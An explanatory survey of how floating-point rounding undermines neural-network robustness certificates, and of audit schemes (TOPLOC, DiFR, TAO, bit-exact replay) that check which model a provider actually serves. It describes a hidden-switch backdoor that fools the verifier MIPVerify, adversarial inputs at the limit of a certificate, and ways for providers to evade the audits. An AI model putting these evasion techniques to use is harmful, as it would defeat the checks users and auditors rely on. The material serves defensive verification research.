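The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel or the Euclidean distance. The claim covers one input at a time, so "95 percent certified" means a program proved the property separately for 95 percent of the test images. A search that finds no adversarial examples does not prove robustness, because an image with 784 pixels has too many neighbours to try them all.

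Verifiers are programs that prove that a network is robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines a proof method as sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that a network is robust at an input or produces an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", but it is usually much faster.

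### Checking two neurons in three ways

Consider a network with one input x and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5).

Class A always scores 0.6, and class B scores h₁ − 2h₂. At x = 0, class B scores 0, so the network outputs A. A verifier has to determine whether the network outputs A for every x between −1 and 1.

- **Interval bounds** give each neuron a range. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so class B could score up to 1. That exceeds 0.6, and the answer is "unknown". The method ignores the fact that h₁ can reach 1 only when h₂ is 0.5.
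- **Linear bounds** keep x in the formulas. On this range h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2, while h₂ is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. Together these limit class B's score to 0.75, which is closer but still "unknown".
- **Exact search** considers which neurons are on. Class B scores 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 0.5, and 1 − x above that. It never scores more than 0.5, so class A always wins.

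Each extra neuron can double the number of cases. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that computing the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their verifier, PyRAT, can split the input range and apply bounds that are quick to compute to each piece. In the example, one cut at 0.5 is enough for linear bounds to succeed. Other complete verifiers turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and pass it to a general-purpose solver.

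### Exact proofs and rounded networks

The three calculations above use exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results. In FP32, the numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0. In FP64, the same expression gives 1.

Suppose class B's score also includes the term 1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴). Its exact value is 0, so the proof by exact search still holds for the network in exact arithmetic. The network people run uses FP32, where the term equals 1, so class B scores at least 1 for every x in the range and the network always answers B.

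Rounding can also affect the verifier's own calculations. Most verifiers compute in FP64 and may add numbers in a different order from the network.

### Images at the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs that contradict MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial MILP solver. They trained two small convolutional networks, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), using a standard method for resisting adversarial examples, and did not tamper with the weights. The networks were provably robust on 94.63 percent of MNIST images, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on 44.73 percent of CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 2/255.

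The search took three steps:

1. Darken a certified test image until MIPVerify can only just certify it, so that darkening it by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image on which the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Change small patches of that image by random amounts of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, keeping the changes that reduce the lead.

The last step works because, for changes this small, rounding moves the scores almost at random. Jia and Rinard tried it on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. The table gives the number of images for which they found a contradiction.

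| Method of computing convolutions | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, NVIDIA's standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded. The Winograd method, which is faster but produces larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these successes.

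These networks were ordinary, but each image was at the very limit of what the verifier could prove. A certified image chosen at random would rarely be so close to that limit, so the result matters more if an attacker can choose the inputs.

An incomplete verifier leaves some slack, which can absorb small errors. Jia and Rinard ran one such verifier, CROWN, on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals and none of the darkened versions, so this search produced no false CROWN certificates.

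They then built a network to defeat CROWN. One class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷. The other class's score comes from a ReLU neuron whose input, in exact arithmetic, can reach zero but never exceeds it, so the first class always has the higher score. In floating point, the neuron's input can end up slightly positive and its score can exceed 10⁻⁷. CROWN merges several layers into one equivalent matrix to save time, so its rounding errors differ from the network's. The researchers found adversarial inputs for all five convolution methods. They point out that a final layer could multiply the scores by ten million and limit them to between −2 and 2, which would make the wrong answer look like an ordinary, confident one.

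Proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 does not reliably protect against rounding error. That margin might be enough for an ordinary network, but someone who designs the weights can magnify the rounding error as much as they like.

### A switch that the verifier rounds away

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network with a hidden switch. Its central neuron computes

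max(0, ωB − ω + 1),

where ω is a huge weight, at least 2⁵⁴, and B is a signal from an earlier neuron. When B is 1, the switch is on and the exact result is 1. When B is even slightly below 1, the result is 0.

The deployed network adds the 1 last, after the two large terms have cancelled, so the switch works. A MILP solver may add the terms in another order. If it adds 1 to ω first, FP64 rounds the 1 away and the neuron appears to be off for every input. The verifier then computes the wrong value, although the network computes the right one. The team tested 500 random settings of another parameter with 17 values of ω. MIPVerify missed the switch every time, with each of three solvers.

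A weight of 2⁵⁴ would make any reviewer suspicious, so the researchers spread it over 20 or 50 layers, where the weights average only about 6.5 or 2.1 respectively. For ω above 2⁵⁴, the verifier still missed the switch every time. At exactly 2⁵⁴, it missed it in 92 to 99 percent of networks, depending on the settings.

They used the switch to add a backdoor to an existing MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its answer by one, reading a 3 as a 4 and a 9 as a 0. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary test accuracy does not change. MIPVerify reported that an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.1 would succeed on 4.38 percent of images, the same figure as for the original network, when the correct figure was 100 percent.

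Two ordinary attack programs found the backdoor, one on more than 30 percent of images and the other on more than 90 percent, so testing would have caught this version. Both programs missed it when the trigger was a pattern in a 3 × 3 corner instead of one pixel.

The team also ran preliminary tests on four other verifiers. ReluVal found the adversarial example in the simple switch network but could not process the backdoored network. On the backdoored network, Neurify wrongly answered "safe" for all 1,000 images, but its internal bounds included infinities and NaNs, which may point to a bug. Nnenum was wrong on 180 of 980 images and undecided on the rest. RefinePoly, which combines a MILP solver with DeepPoly, was wrong on 33 of 980. DeepPoly's designers say it accounts for floating-point rounding.

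Zombori and colleagues propose a simple defence of randomly changing every weight by about one part in a billion before verification. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11 percent. With ω at 2⁵⁴, the two large terms no longer cancel, which leaves a remainder of roughly ten million, either positive or negative. If the remainder is negative, the switch stays off permanently. If it is positive, the verifier can detect the switch, and in the tests it then revealed the backdoor on 98.3 percent of images. The defence targets only this construction, and they expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

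### Rounding outward

With outward rounding, the verifier stores each quantity as a lower and an upper limit and rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the limits always enclose the exact result despite its own rounding errors. For the switch with ω = 2⁵⁴, adding the 1 first gives a range from ω to ω + 4, because FP64 numbers of that size are 4 apart. Subtracting ω leaves a range from 0 to 4, so the verifier cannot conclude that the neuron is off.

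Lemesle and colleagues use this method in PyRAT, which placed second in the 2024 edition of an annual verification contest. PyRAT's more precise bounds also don't depend on a solver's accuracy, because it rewrites the optimization problem so that any candidate solution gives a valid bound. A bad candidate only makes the bound looser.

PyRAT's sound mode makes the analysis slower. It needs to control the direction of rounding, which PyRAT can do on a CPU but not on a GPU, so anyone who uses a GPU for a large network loses the guarantee. Users can also turn the sound mode off for a faster analysis.

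### Whether exact arithmetic is the right target

Outward rounding gives bounds that contain the network's output in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue that users instead need bounds on what the deployed program returns, which depends on its number format and order of operations. They built the networks mentioned earlier, whose behaviour changes with the precision or the order of addition, for example by swapping two classes. They proved that such networks mislead every sound verifier they knew of.

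In the earlier example, a verifier that computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right gets the range [1, 1] without any rounding. An FP32 network that adds the 1 before subtracting returns 0. The range is correct for exact arithmetic but does not contain the deployed network's output.

Outward rounding can still enclose the deployed result if the verifier performs the same operations as the network, in the same order and format. This is because rounding to nearest returns a value between the results of rounding down and rounding up. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in FP32, outward rounding gives a range from 0 to 2, which contains both answers. But linear bounds combine several layers into one formula, so they do not follow the network's steps. The order of operations may also be unknown, or vary with the other requests in a batch. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways. Zombori and colleagues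 warned that a verifier would have to cover every order the hardware might use.

Checking each order of addition separately is infeasible, but the worst-case bound for a dot product covers them all. Verifiers that enclose only the exact output should enclose the computed output instead, and they can do so without knowing the order of additions. This requires a looser bound, so the practical questions are how much certified accuracy is lost and whether rounding matters for networks that weren't deliberately built to exploit it.

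### False certificates from an exact certifier

Murray addressed both questions using Lipschitz certification, an incomplete method based on how fast the scores can change. If the lead of the winning class can change by at most L for each unit of distance, then the network is robust whenever

lead at x > L × ε.

The constant L is the product of the layers' largest stretch factors. In the two-neuron network, these are √2 and √5, so L is about 3.16. With a lead of 0.6 at x = 0, the check certifies a radius of up to 0.19, although the network outputs A for every x. The check is crude but takes only milliseconds per input, and this much slack might seem enough to absorb any rounding.

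The work started from a certifier that Murray and two colleagues had formally verified. It computes in exact fractions, so only the network's own rounding could make its certificates wrong. A search found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers, so the slack does not remove the problem. In FP32, the false certificates were for radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In FP16, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009, still at least 15 times smaller than those people normally certify for these networks.

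Murray then searched around ordinary test images at the usual radii and found no false certificates on any of the three networks. He did find some after adding a large constant to the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer, as in the MNIST network described earlier. The certificates hardly changed, because this change does not affect L. On MNIST, 9,549 of the 10,000 test images still had certificates, and he found counterexamples to 24 of them. He found counterexamples to 204 certificates (2.5 percent) on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and to 370 (7.9 percent) on CIFAR-10. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

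For ordinary FP32 networks, rounding seems to have had no practical effect on these certificates. But a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish an ordinary network from a rigged one, so it is a poor safeguard when the user does not trust the source of the weights.

### Adding rounding to the certificate

A rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant of its own. Two inputs that differ by almost nothing can give scores that differ by a whole rounding step, so the ratio between the two changes can be enormous. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's constant L and subtracts the rounding errors separately:

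computed lead at x − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ accounts for rounding that may have increased the lead at x, and E₂ accounts for rounding that may reduce the lead at any other input within the radius. Both come from the layer-by-layer error bound described earlier, which holds for any order of addition.

Murray tested the certifier on six FP32 networks with 5 to 12 hidden layers and about 0.2 million to 4.2 million weights. Besides the three image sets already mentioned, the tests included EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS, a physics task with 28 input values. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the program certifies. The last column uses an optional step, in which the developer also runs the network in FP64 to measure some quantities that the theory would otherwise overestimate.

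| Network | Weights (millions) | Test accuracy | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, with rounding | Certified, with rounding and FP64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.4 | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.7 | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 2.3 | 83.59 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |
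| HIGGS | 4.2 | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |

Allowing for rounding lowered certified accuracy by less than 4 points on five of the six networks, and by less than 1.5 points with the FP64 measurements. The CIFAR-10 network lost more than half of its certified accuracy. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input values, and CIFAR-10 images have many pixels but a small radius. The length of the input vector was about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the EMNIST network with 62 classes. That EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and lost less than a point, so network size is not the main reason for the CIFAR-10 loss.

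Most of the certificates that the new certifier no longer issues were probably true, but its guarantee holds even when an attacker has chosen the weights. It issued none of the false certificates found in the earlier searches, and it certified nothing on the rigged networks at the usual radii.

Murray compared the results with ERAN, an older public verifier that includes DeepPoly and can account for floating-point rounding. ERAN's own FP32 mode certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers. Even when Murray changed it to undercount the rounding, its certified accuracy fell from 41.26 to 3.00 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 54.54 to 0.69 percent on EMNIST with 47 classes. ERAN adds a rounding allowance to every product, and these allowances compound through the network, whereas Murray's method subtracts one total at the end. His certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a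 laptop, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for ERAN on a data-centre GPU. The two tools measure distance differently, so Murray converted the radius to a smaller region for ERAN, which made its task easier.

The Rocq proofs apply only to a network that runs as the theory assumes. TensorFlow, for example, turns subnormal FP32 numbers into zero, so Murray ran the networks in a plain single-threaded program instead. An extension of the theory covers software that turns these numbers into zero, but he has not checked the extension in Rocq. The theory does not yet cover fused operations or the matrix kernels of particular chips, so the objection of Szász and colleagues still applies on most GPUs.

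### Modelling every operation exactly

Some verifiers model the floating-point operations themselves instead of using general error bounds. One approach translates the network into a C program and analyses it with a tool that models C's arithmetic bit by bit. Murray reports that a recent benchmark of this kind contains networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and that the available tools solve few of its problems. FMIPVerify, which adds rounding to the MILP approach, has handled only networks about a tenth the size of Murray's, on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

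Jia and Rinard considered solving the MILP problem in exact fractions. That would fix the verifier's errors, but the certificate would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which common deep-learning software does not offer. They found it more promising to change the network. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every intermediate value is a multiple of another, the exact results all lie on a grid. If the grid spacing is more than twice the largest rounding error, the program can recover each exact result by rounding to the nearest grid point. Verification would then be sound and complete in principle. But the network has to be trained for such coarse values, and in 2020 researchers knew much less about making such networks robust than ordinary ones.

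### The distance to language models

An 8-billion-parameter language model has about 1,900 times as many weights as Murray's largest network, which has 4.2 million. Size alone may not be the worst obstacle, since he notes that Lipschitz certification has reached models with a billion parameters. But that certification, like most work in the field, assumes exact arithmetic.

Low-precision number formats are harder to certify. Murray's certifier rejects any layer in which the number of inputs times the unit roundoff is 1 or more, because the bounds there are useless. In BF16 this rules out every layer with 256 or more inputs, and layers in language models have thousands. Even in FP16, neither his certifier nor ERAN certified any test input. Kernels that add BF16 products in FP32 are far more accurate than this analysis assumes, and Murray suggests modelling them as one of the next steps.

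The theory also covers only activation functions that cause no rounding, such as ReLU. It would need extra terms for smoother functions and for residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so an attention layer has no fixed weight matrix whose stretch factor would limit the change in its output. Murray's networks were trained to keep L small, unlike ordinary language models, and this training may limit what a network can learn. His CIFAR-10 classifier is right on only 57.74 percent of images, while conventional classifiers exceed 90 percent.

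The requirement is stricter still for generated text, because a proof about a whole answer needs a certificate for every token. At the rate Cooper and colleagues measured, a 1,000-token answer would have about ten positions where the top two logits differ by less than 0.1. A certificate would fail at any position where the error bound exceeded the gap between those logits.

It is also unclear which property to prove. Lemesle and colleagues describe properties for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, such as a limit on one score whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The network's inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can state which range of inputs should give which answer. Changing a pixel slightly should not change what a photograph shows, but changing one word of a prompt can reverse the correct answer, so the distance between two prompts is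 a poor guide to whether their answers should agree.

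## Checking which model was run when honest results differ

A certificate or a safety test applies to one model, but the customers of an online service cannot see which model it runs. A provider could save money by serving a smaller model, or a 4-bit copy, under the original's name. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also considers billing fraud in services that charge for a model's reasoning but hide it, where a provider could bill for tokens that the model never generated.

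An auditor who has the weights could rerun the model on the same prompt and compare the results. But two honest runs on different chips, or in batches of different sizes, can differ in their last digits. Honest providers will then fail the check if the auditor insists on identical results, but a 4-bit copy of the model may pass if the auditor allows a wide margin. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) calls an audit that requires exact agreement "one library upgrade away from false-positiving an honest participant".

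A provider can also attach a short cryptographic proof that it did the computation correctly, so the checker doesn't have to rerun the model. These proofs are still too slow for everyday use. One such system, zkLLM, takes more than ten minutes to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, and it replaces floating-point numbers with integers. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) estimate in *TOPLOC* that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take about 23 days.

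### Making honest runs agree bit for bit

In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee identifies the correct one, as long as at least one provider is honest. For a training job, the providers send hashes of their saved checkpoints. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely. The referee finds the first training step where the hashes differ, then the first operation in that step where they differ, and recomputes only that operation. If each provider saves 20 checkpoints, a dispute requires each to repeat less than 6 percent of the training.

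Any difference in the bits changes the hash, so honest providers must produce identical bits. The team's library, RepOps, adds the terms of each dot product one after another in a fixed order and computes only separate dot products in parallel. On an A100, answering prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 98 percent longer than with ordinary PyTorch, and fine-tuning took 126 percent longer. With the 1-billion-parameter version, answering took 58 percent longer on an A100 and 218 percent longer on an older T4. RepOps works only in FP32, on a single GPU, and on hardware that follows IEEE 754, which rules out the tensor cores that make low-precision arithmetic fast.

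Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed logging the rounding decisions instead. Their trainer computes in FP64 and rounds the results to FP32. Two chips then disagree only if their FP64 results fall on opposite sides of a midpoint between two FP32 numbers. On a machine that keeps three digits, for example, 2.34501 rounds to 2.35 and 2.34499 to 2.34. In such close cases, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor's machine follows the record. According to Arun and colleagues, training a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters this way produces 18 MB of records per step and takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. They object that the method assumes hardware differences never grow beyond the extra digits of FP64, which nobody can guarantee.

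Integers avoid the problem, because whole numbers give the same sum in any order unless they overflow. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical hashes of a language model's logits on ARM and x86-64 processors. However, the integer model is not quite the same as the original. In an image model, the raw outputs differed from the floating-point version's by up to 0.049, although both versions selected the same pixels.

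Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, leaves the fast kernels alone and records enough to repeat their rounding. In tests with unmodified serving software, results were bitwise identical whenever five things stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format served
- the way the model was divided among GPUs
- the software versions
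- the batch size at each pass of the model

Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per pass. The text of the other requests in the batch made no difference, so an auditor would not need to see other customers' prompts. The exceptions were some integer-quantized models, whose kernels used atomic additions.

The auditor doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, including the way tensor cores cut off digits. It matched all 71 million intermediate values in an attention block of Qwen3-4B run on 4,000 tokens of text. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or some proprietary kernels that the H100 uses for short texts.

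Emulation is slow, but an auditor can check a random sample. If a provider misreports a fraction p of its records, the chance that k checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the total number of records. Cankaya estimates that this many checks, at 6,000 tokens each, would keep about three large processors busy for a day, or at least ten times as many with the overhead of emulation.

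The work is meant for agreements between rival countries to limit AI development, where a government might hide computation inside a monitored data centre. Exact matching prevents the government from disguising that computation as rounding noise. But the provider has to report its set-up truthfully and in full, which many commercial hosts would prefer not to do.

### TAO: a tolerance for each operation

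Yao and colleagues designed TAO for providers with different chips and kernels. It accepts results that differ slightly, with a separate limit for each operation in the network.

1. The model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations, along with the tolerances.
2. The provider runs the model and publishes a hash that ties together the model, the input and the output. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands.
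3. A challenger who reruns the model and finds too large a difference can open a dispute. The provider splits the list of operations into consecutive blocks and commits to the values that enter and leave each one. The challenger recomputes the blocks and names the first whose output is outside the tolerance. The provider then splits that block, and so on.
4. When a single operation remains, both sides have already accepted its inputs, so a referee only has to check its output.

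A network of a few thousand operations takes about 11 rounds if the provider splits the list in half each round, and about three if it splits the list into 12 blocks. Because the search narrows to a single operation, TAO never needs a bound that covers more than one.

There are two tolerances, one proved and one measured. The proved tolerance is the bound from the standard model, and exceeding it is enough to lose the dispute. To set the measured one, Yao and colleagues ran 50 sample inputs for each operation on four types of GPU and recorded the differences between each pair, including the typical and largest ones. They set the limits at three times the largest figures across all pairs and inputs. If the disputed output is within the proved bound, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output also meets the measured limits. This step assumes that most of the committee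 is honest.

TAO's required settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 percent, not counting the overhead of FP32, which TAO uses throughout. In a dispute, the challenger does between 0.4 and 1.2 times the work of a normal pass.

To test the tolerances, Yao and colleagues played a dishonest provider who knows all the limits. Their attack uses gradients to find small changes to the intermediate values that stay within the limits and push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. They sorted the wrong answers into five groups by how far they trailed the right one, and the table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded in the most vulnerable group.

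| Tolerance | BERT-large (text classifier) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) | Qwen3-8B (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved worst-case bound | 58.6 | 0 | 12.6 |
| Probabilistic bound | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Measured limits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured limits, tripled again | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On hardware that fits the standard model, an honest provider's rounding errors stay within the proved bound whatever the order of addition. Because the bound covers every order, it is usually far larger than the real errors. An attacker can use this gap to change thousands of operations at once, with every change in the same direction.

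With the measured limits, failed attacks on Qwen3-8B closed only about 4 percent of the gap between the right and wrong answers. This is good evidence that this attack fails, but it doesn't prove that every attack would. The measured limits also raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3 percent on the kinds of GPU tested.

Occasional checks are enough to make cheating unprofitable if the financial penalty is larger than the money saved by cheating divided by the chance of being caught. If secretly using a smaller model saves a provider $1 per job and checks catch 5 percent of the jobs where it is used, the penalty has to exceed $20.

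In language models, a tolerated difference can change which token is most probable. Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for choosing between nearly tied tokens. Two honest runs could still disagree about whether a token is close enough to count as tied, but less often than they would disagree about which token is most probable.

### Comparing tokens and activations with a trusted run

Both of these methods check individual operations. An option that takes less computation is to run the model once over the finished text on trusted hardware and look at a few numbers near the end of the network. This is faster than generating the text because the program already has every token and can process them together.

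Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, records the 128 largest values of the model's last hidden state, the vector from which it computes the logits, once every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes. Large values are less affected by cancellation than small ones, so they are the most stable across chips. The auditor recomputes the values and counts how many have a different exponent, with a limit of 38 mismatches. Across different GPUs and attention kernels, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches out of 128. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as one telling the model to praise tacos, gave at least 67, and using a different model gave at least 125.

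TOPLOC also caught providers who claimed FP32 and ran BF16. FP8 was much harder to distinguish from BF16, and Ong and colleagues think it may be possible to tell them apart only if both sides use the same hardware and attention kernel. Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, has used it while training a model on other people's computers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, and that checking only a random sample is faster still.

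A provider can still pass this check by generating the text with a small model and then running the large model over it once to obtain the right hidden states.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close the loophole by checking the choice of each token. Many serving programs sample by adding random noise to every logit and taking the highest total. If the auditor knows the random seed, it can add exactly the same noise, and an honest provider should nearly always get the same token. In their tests, over 98 percent of tokens matched. When the tokens differ, the score is

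(auditor's top total) − (auditor's total for the provider's token).

Suppose the auditor computes totals of 20.10 for "know" and 20.05 for "have", and the provider chose "have". The score is the difference, 0.05, which rounding could easily cause. A score of 3 would need another explanation. One token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the scores over many tokens.

This method, Token-DiFR, separated 4-bit copies from honest BF16 runs almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a key-value cache stored in FP8, because the altered model still chose the same token more than 95 percent of the time. A simpler test averages the probability that the original model gives to the provider's tokens. It needs no seed but is easy to fool. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until that average matched, the simpler test did little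 better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

Their second method, Activation-DiFR, has the provider send a random projection of the hidden state, a few numbers that roughly preserve the distances between vectors. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it detected 4-bit weights in two to four tokens and an FP8 cache in about four. Unlike Token-DiFR, Activation-DiFR has the same loophole as TOPLOC, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods when the stakes are high.

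### Providers who keep their weights secret

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. Customers of these models can already use it by requesting greedy answers, which need no seed, and replaying them on a trusted machine. A dishonest provider could evade this check by running the full model only for greedy requests.

For closed models, Guo and colleagues have the provider publish a commitment to its full-precision model, which binds it to those weights without revealing them. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and later asks the provider to prove how far its logits were from those of the committed model. Because the proof covers only this distance, the logits don't have to match bit for bit. The provider proves only a small random sample of requests, so the whole scheme reduced throughput by about 1 percent.

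Such a test can detect cheating even if it misses most bad answers. Guo and colleagues consider a tolerance wide enough that honest providers are never flagged and only 1 percent of bad answers are caught. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, each audit has a one in a thousand chance of catching it, and about 3,000 audits give a 95 percent chance. A large service may answer billions of requests a day, so 3,000 audits would cover a tiny fraction of them.

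Customers can do less without the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for online models, found only one such method that a customer can run alone. That method, model equality testing, compares a service's answers with samples from the reference weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it detected a typical alteration 77 percent of the time. Without reference weights, it can show only that a service has changed since an earlier test. It also cannot check whether the bill is correct.

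Detection also depends on the model's size. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier recognized 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model almost perfectly but did no better than chance with the 8-billion-parameter model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which compares the distributions of single-token answers, lists the risk that a provider could recognize public audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

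### Choosing a tolerance

Suppose a check gives each answer a score that measures its distance from a trusted run. Honest answers score 10 on average and answers from a quantized substitute score 16, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Honest answers from another type of GPU score 12 on average. The auditor rejects any score above the tolerance. The table gives the error rates in percent for single answers and for averages of four answers, which have half the standard deviation.

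| Tolerance | One answer: false alarms | One answer: missed substitutes | Four answers: false alarms | Four answers: false alarms, other GPU | Four answers: missed substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 50 | 0.003 |
| 13 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 15.9 | 0.1 |
| 14 | 2.3 | 15.9 | 0.003 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 30.9 | below 0.001 | 0.1 | 15.9 |

With one answer, widening the tolerance rejects fewer honest providers but passes the substitute more often. Averaging four answers makes both errors rare at a tolerance of 13, but only if every provider uses the auditor's type of GPU. Allowing for the other GPU requires a tolerance of 14 or 15, which lets the substitute pass more often. Averaging 16 answers would allow for both GPUs and reduce both error rates to 0.003 percent at a tolerance of 14.

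Checking more answers helps only if the substitute is further from the trusted run than every honest set-up. This condition can fail. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly in Hugging Face's software, its largest differences from vLLM were about the same size as those caused by an FP8 cache. They left these runs out of the honest group and said that users have to decide whether such a difference is acceptable. Different hardware also made the FP8 cache harder to detect in this model. For the same near-perfect accuracy, Activation-DiFR needed 0.375 bytes per token when both sides used H200 chips and 30 bytes when the provider used an A100.

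A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest set-up also lets a cheater change more without being caught. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this for files of quantized weights, which can differ slightly depending on the software that made them. To avoid flagging any of five honest pairs of files, the rule for detecting tampering had to ignore unusual differences in up to 0.19 percent of the weights. It caught all tampering that affected 0.2 percent or more. In a format with 1.1 billion weights, 0.19 percent is about two million weights.

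*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that recomputing in FP32 instead of BF16 made the differences between honest runs 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. A checker can also compare rounded values, as *Signed but Steerable* (2026) does for databases of text converted to vectors. In these databases, a change of batch size alters FP16 coordinates by up to about 0.0001. Values of 0.3120 and 0.3121 both round to 0.3, so they match. But 0.3499 rounds to 0.3 and 0.3501 rounds to 0.4, so the checker marks values that close to a rounding midpoint as ambiguous instead of treating them as tampering.

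Measured tolerances apply only to the set-ups tested. Cankaya found that versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, gave identical bits on A100 chips, but that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the hidden states of one model by 1 to 5 percent. Past measurements could not have predicted which update was harmless. A proved bound would still cover a new chip or library that met its assumptions, but it would also permit the extra deviation that the attacks on TAO exploited.

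Yao and colleagues suggest approving a list of set-ups in advance and measuring again whenever a new one appears. Until those measurements are made, an honest provider with a new chip may lose disputes. The measurements also have to come from machines that the auditor trusts, because a provider who supplied its own measurements could widen the tolerance enough for a substitute model to pass.
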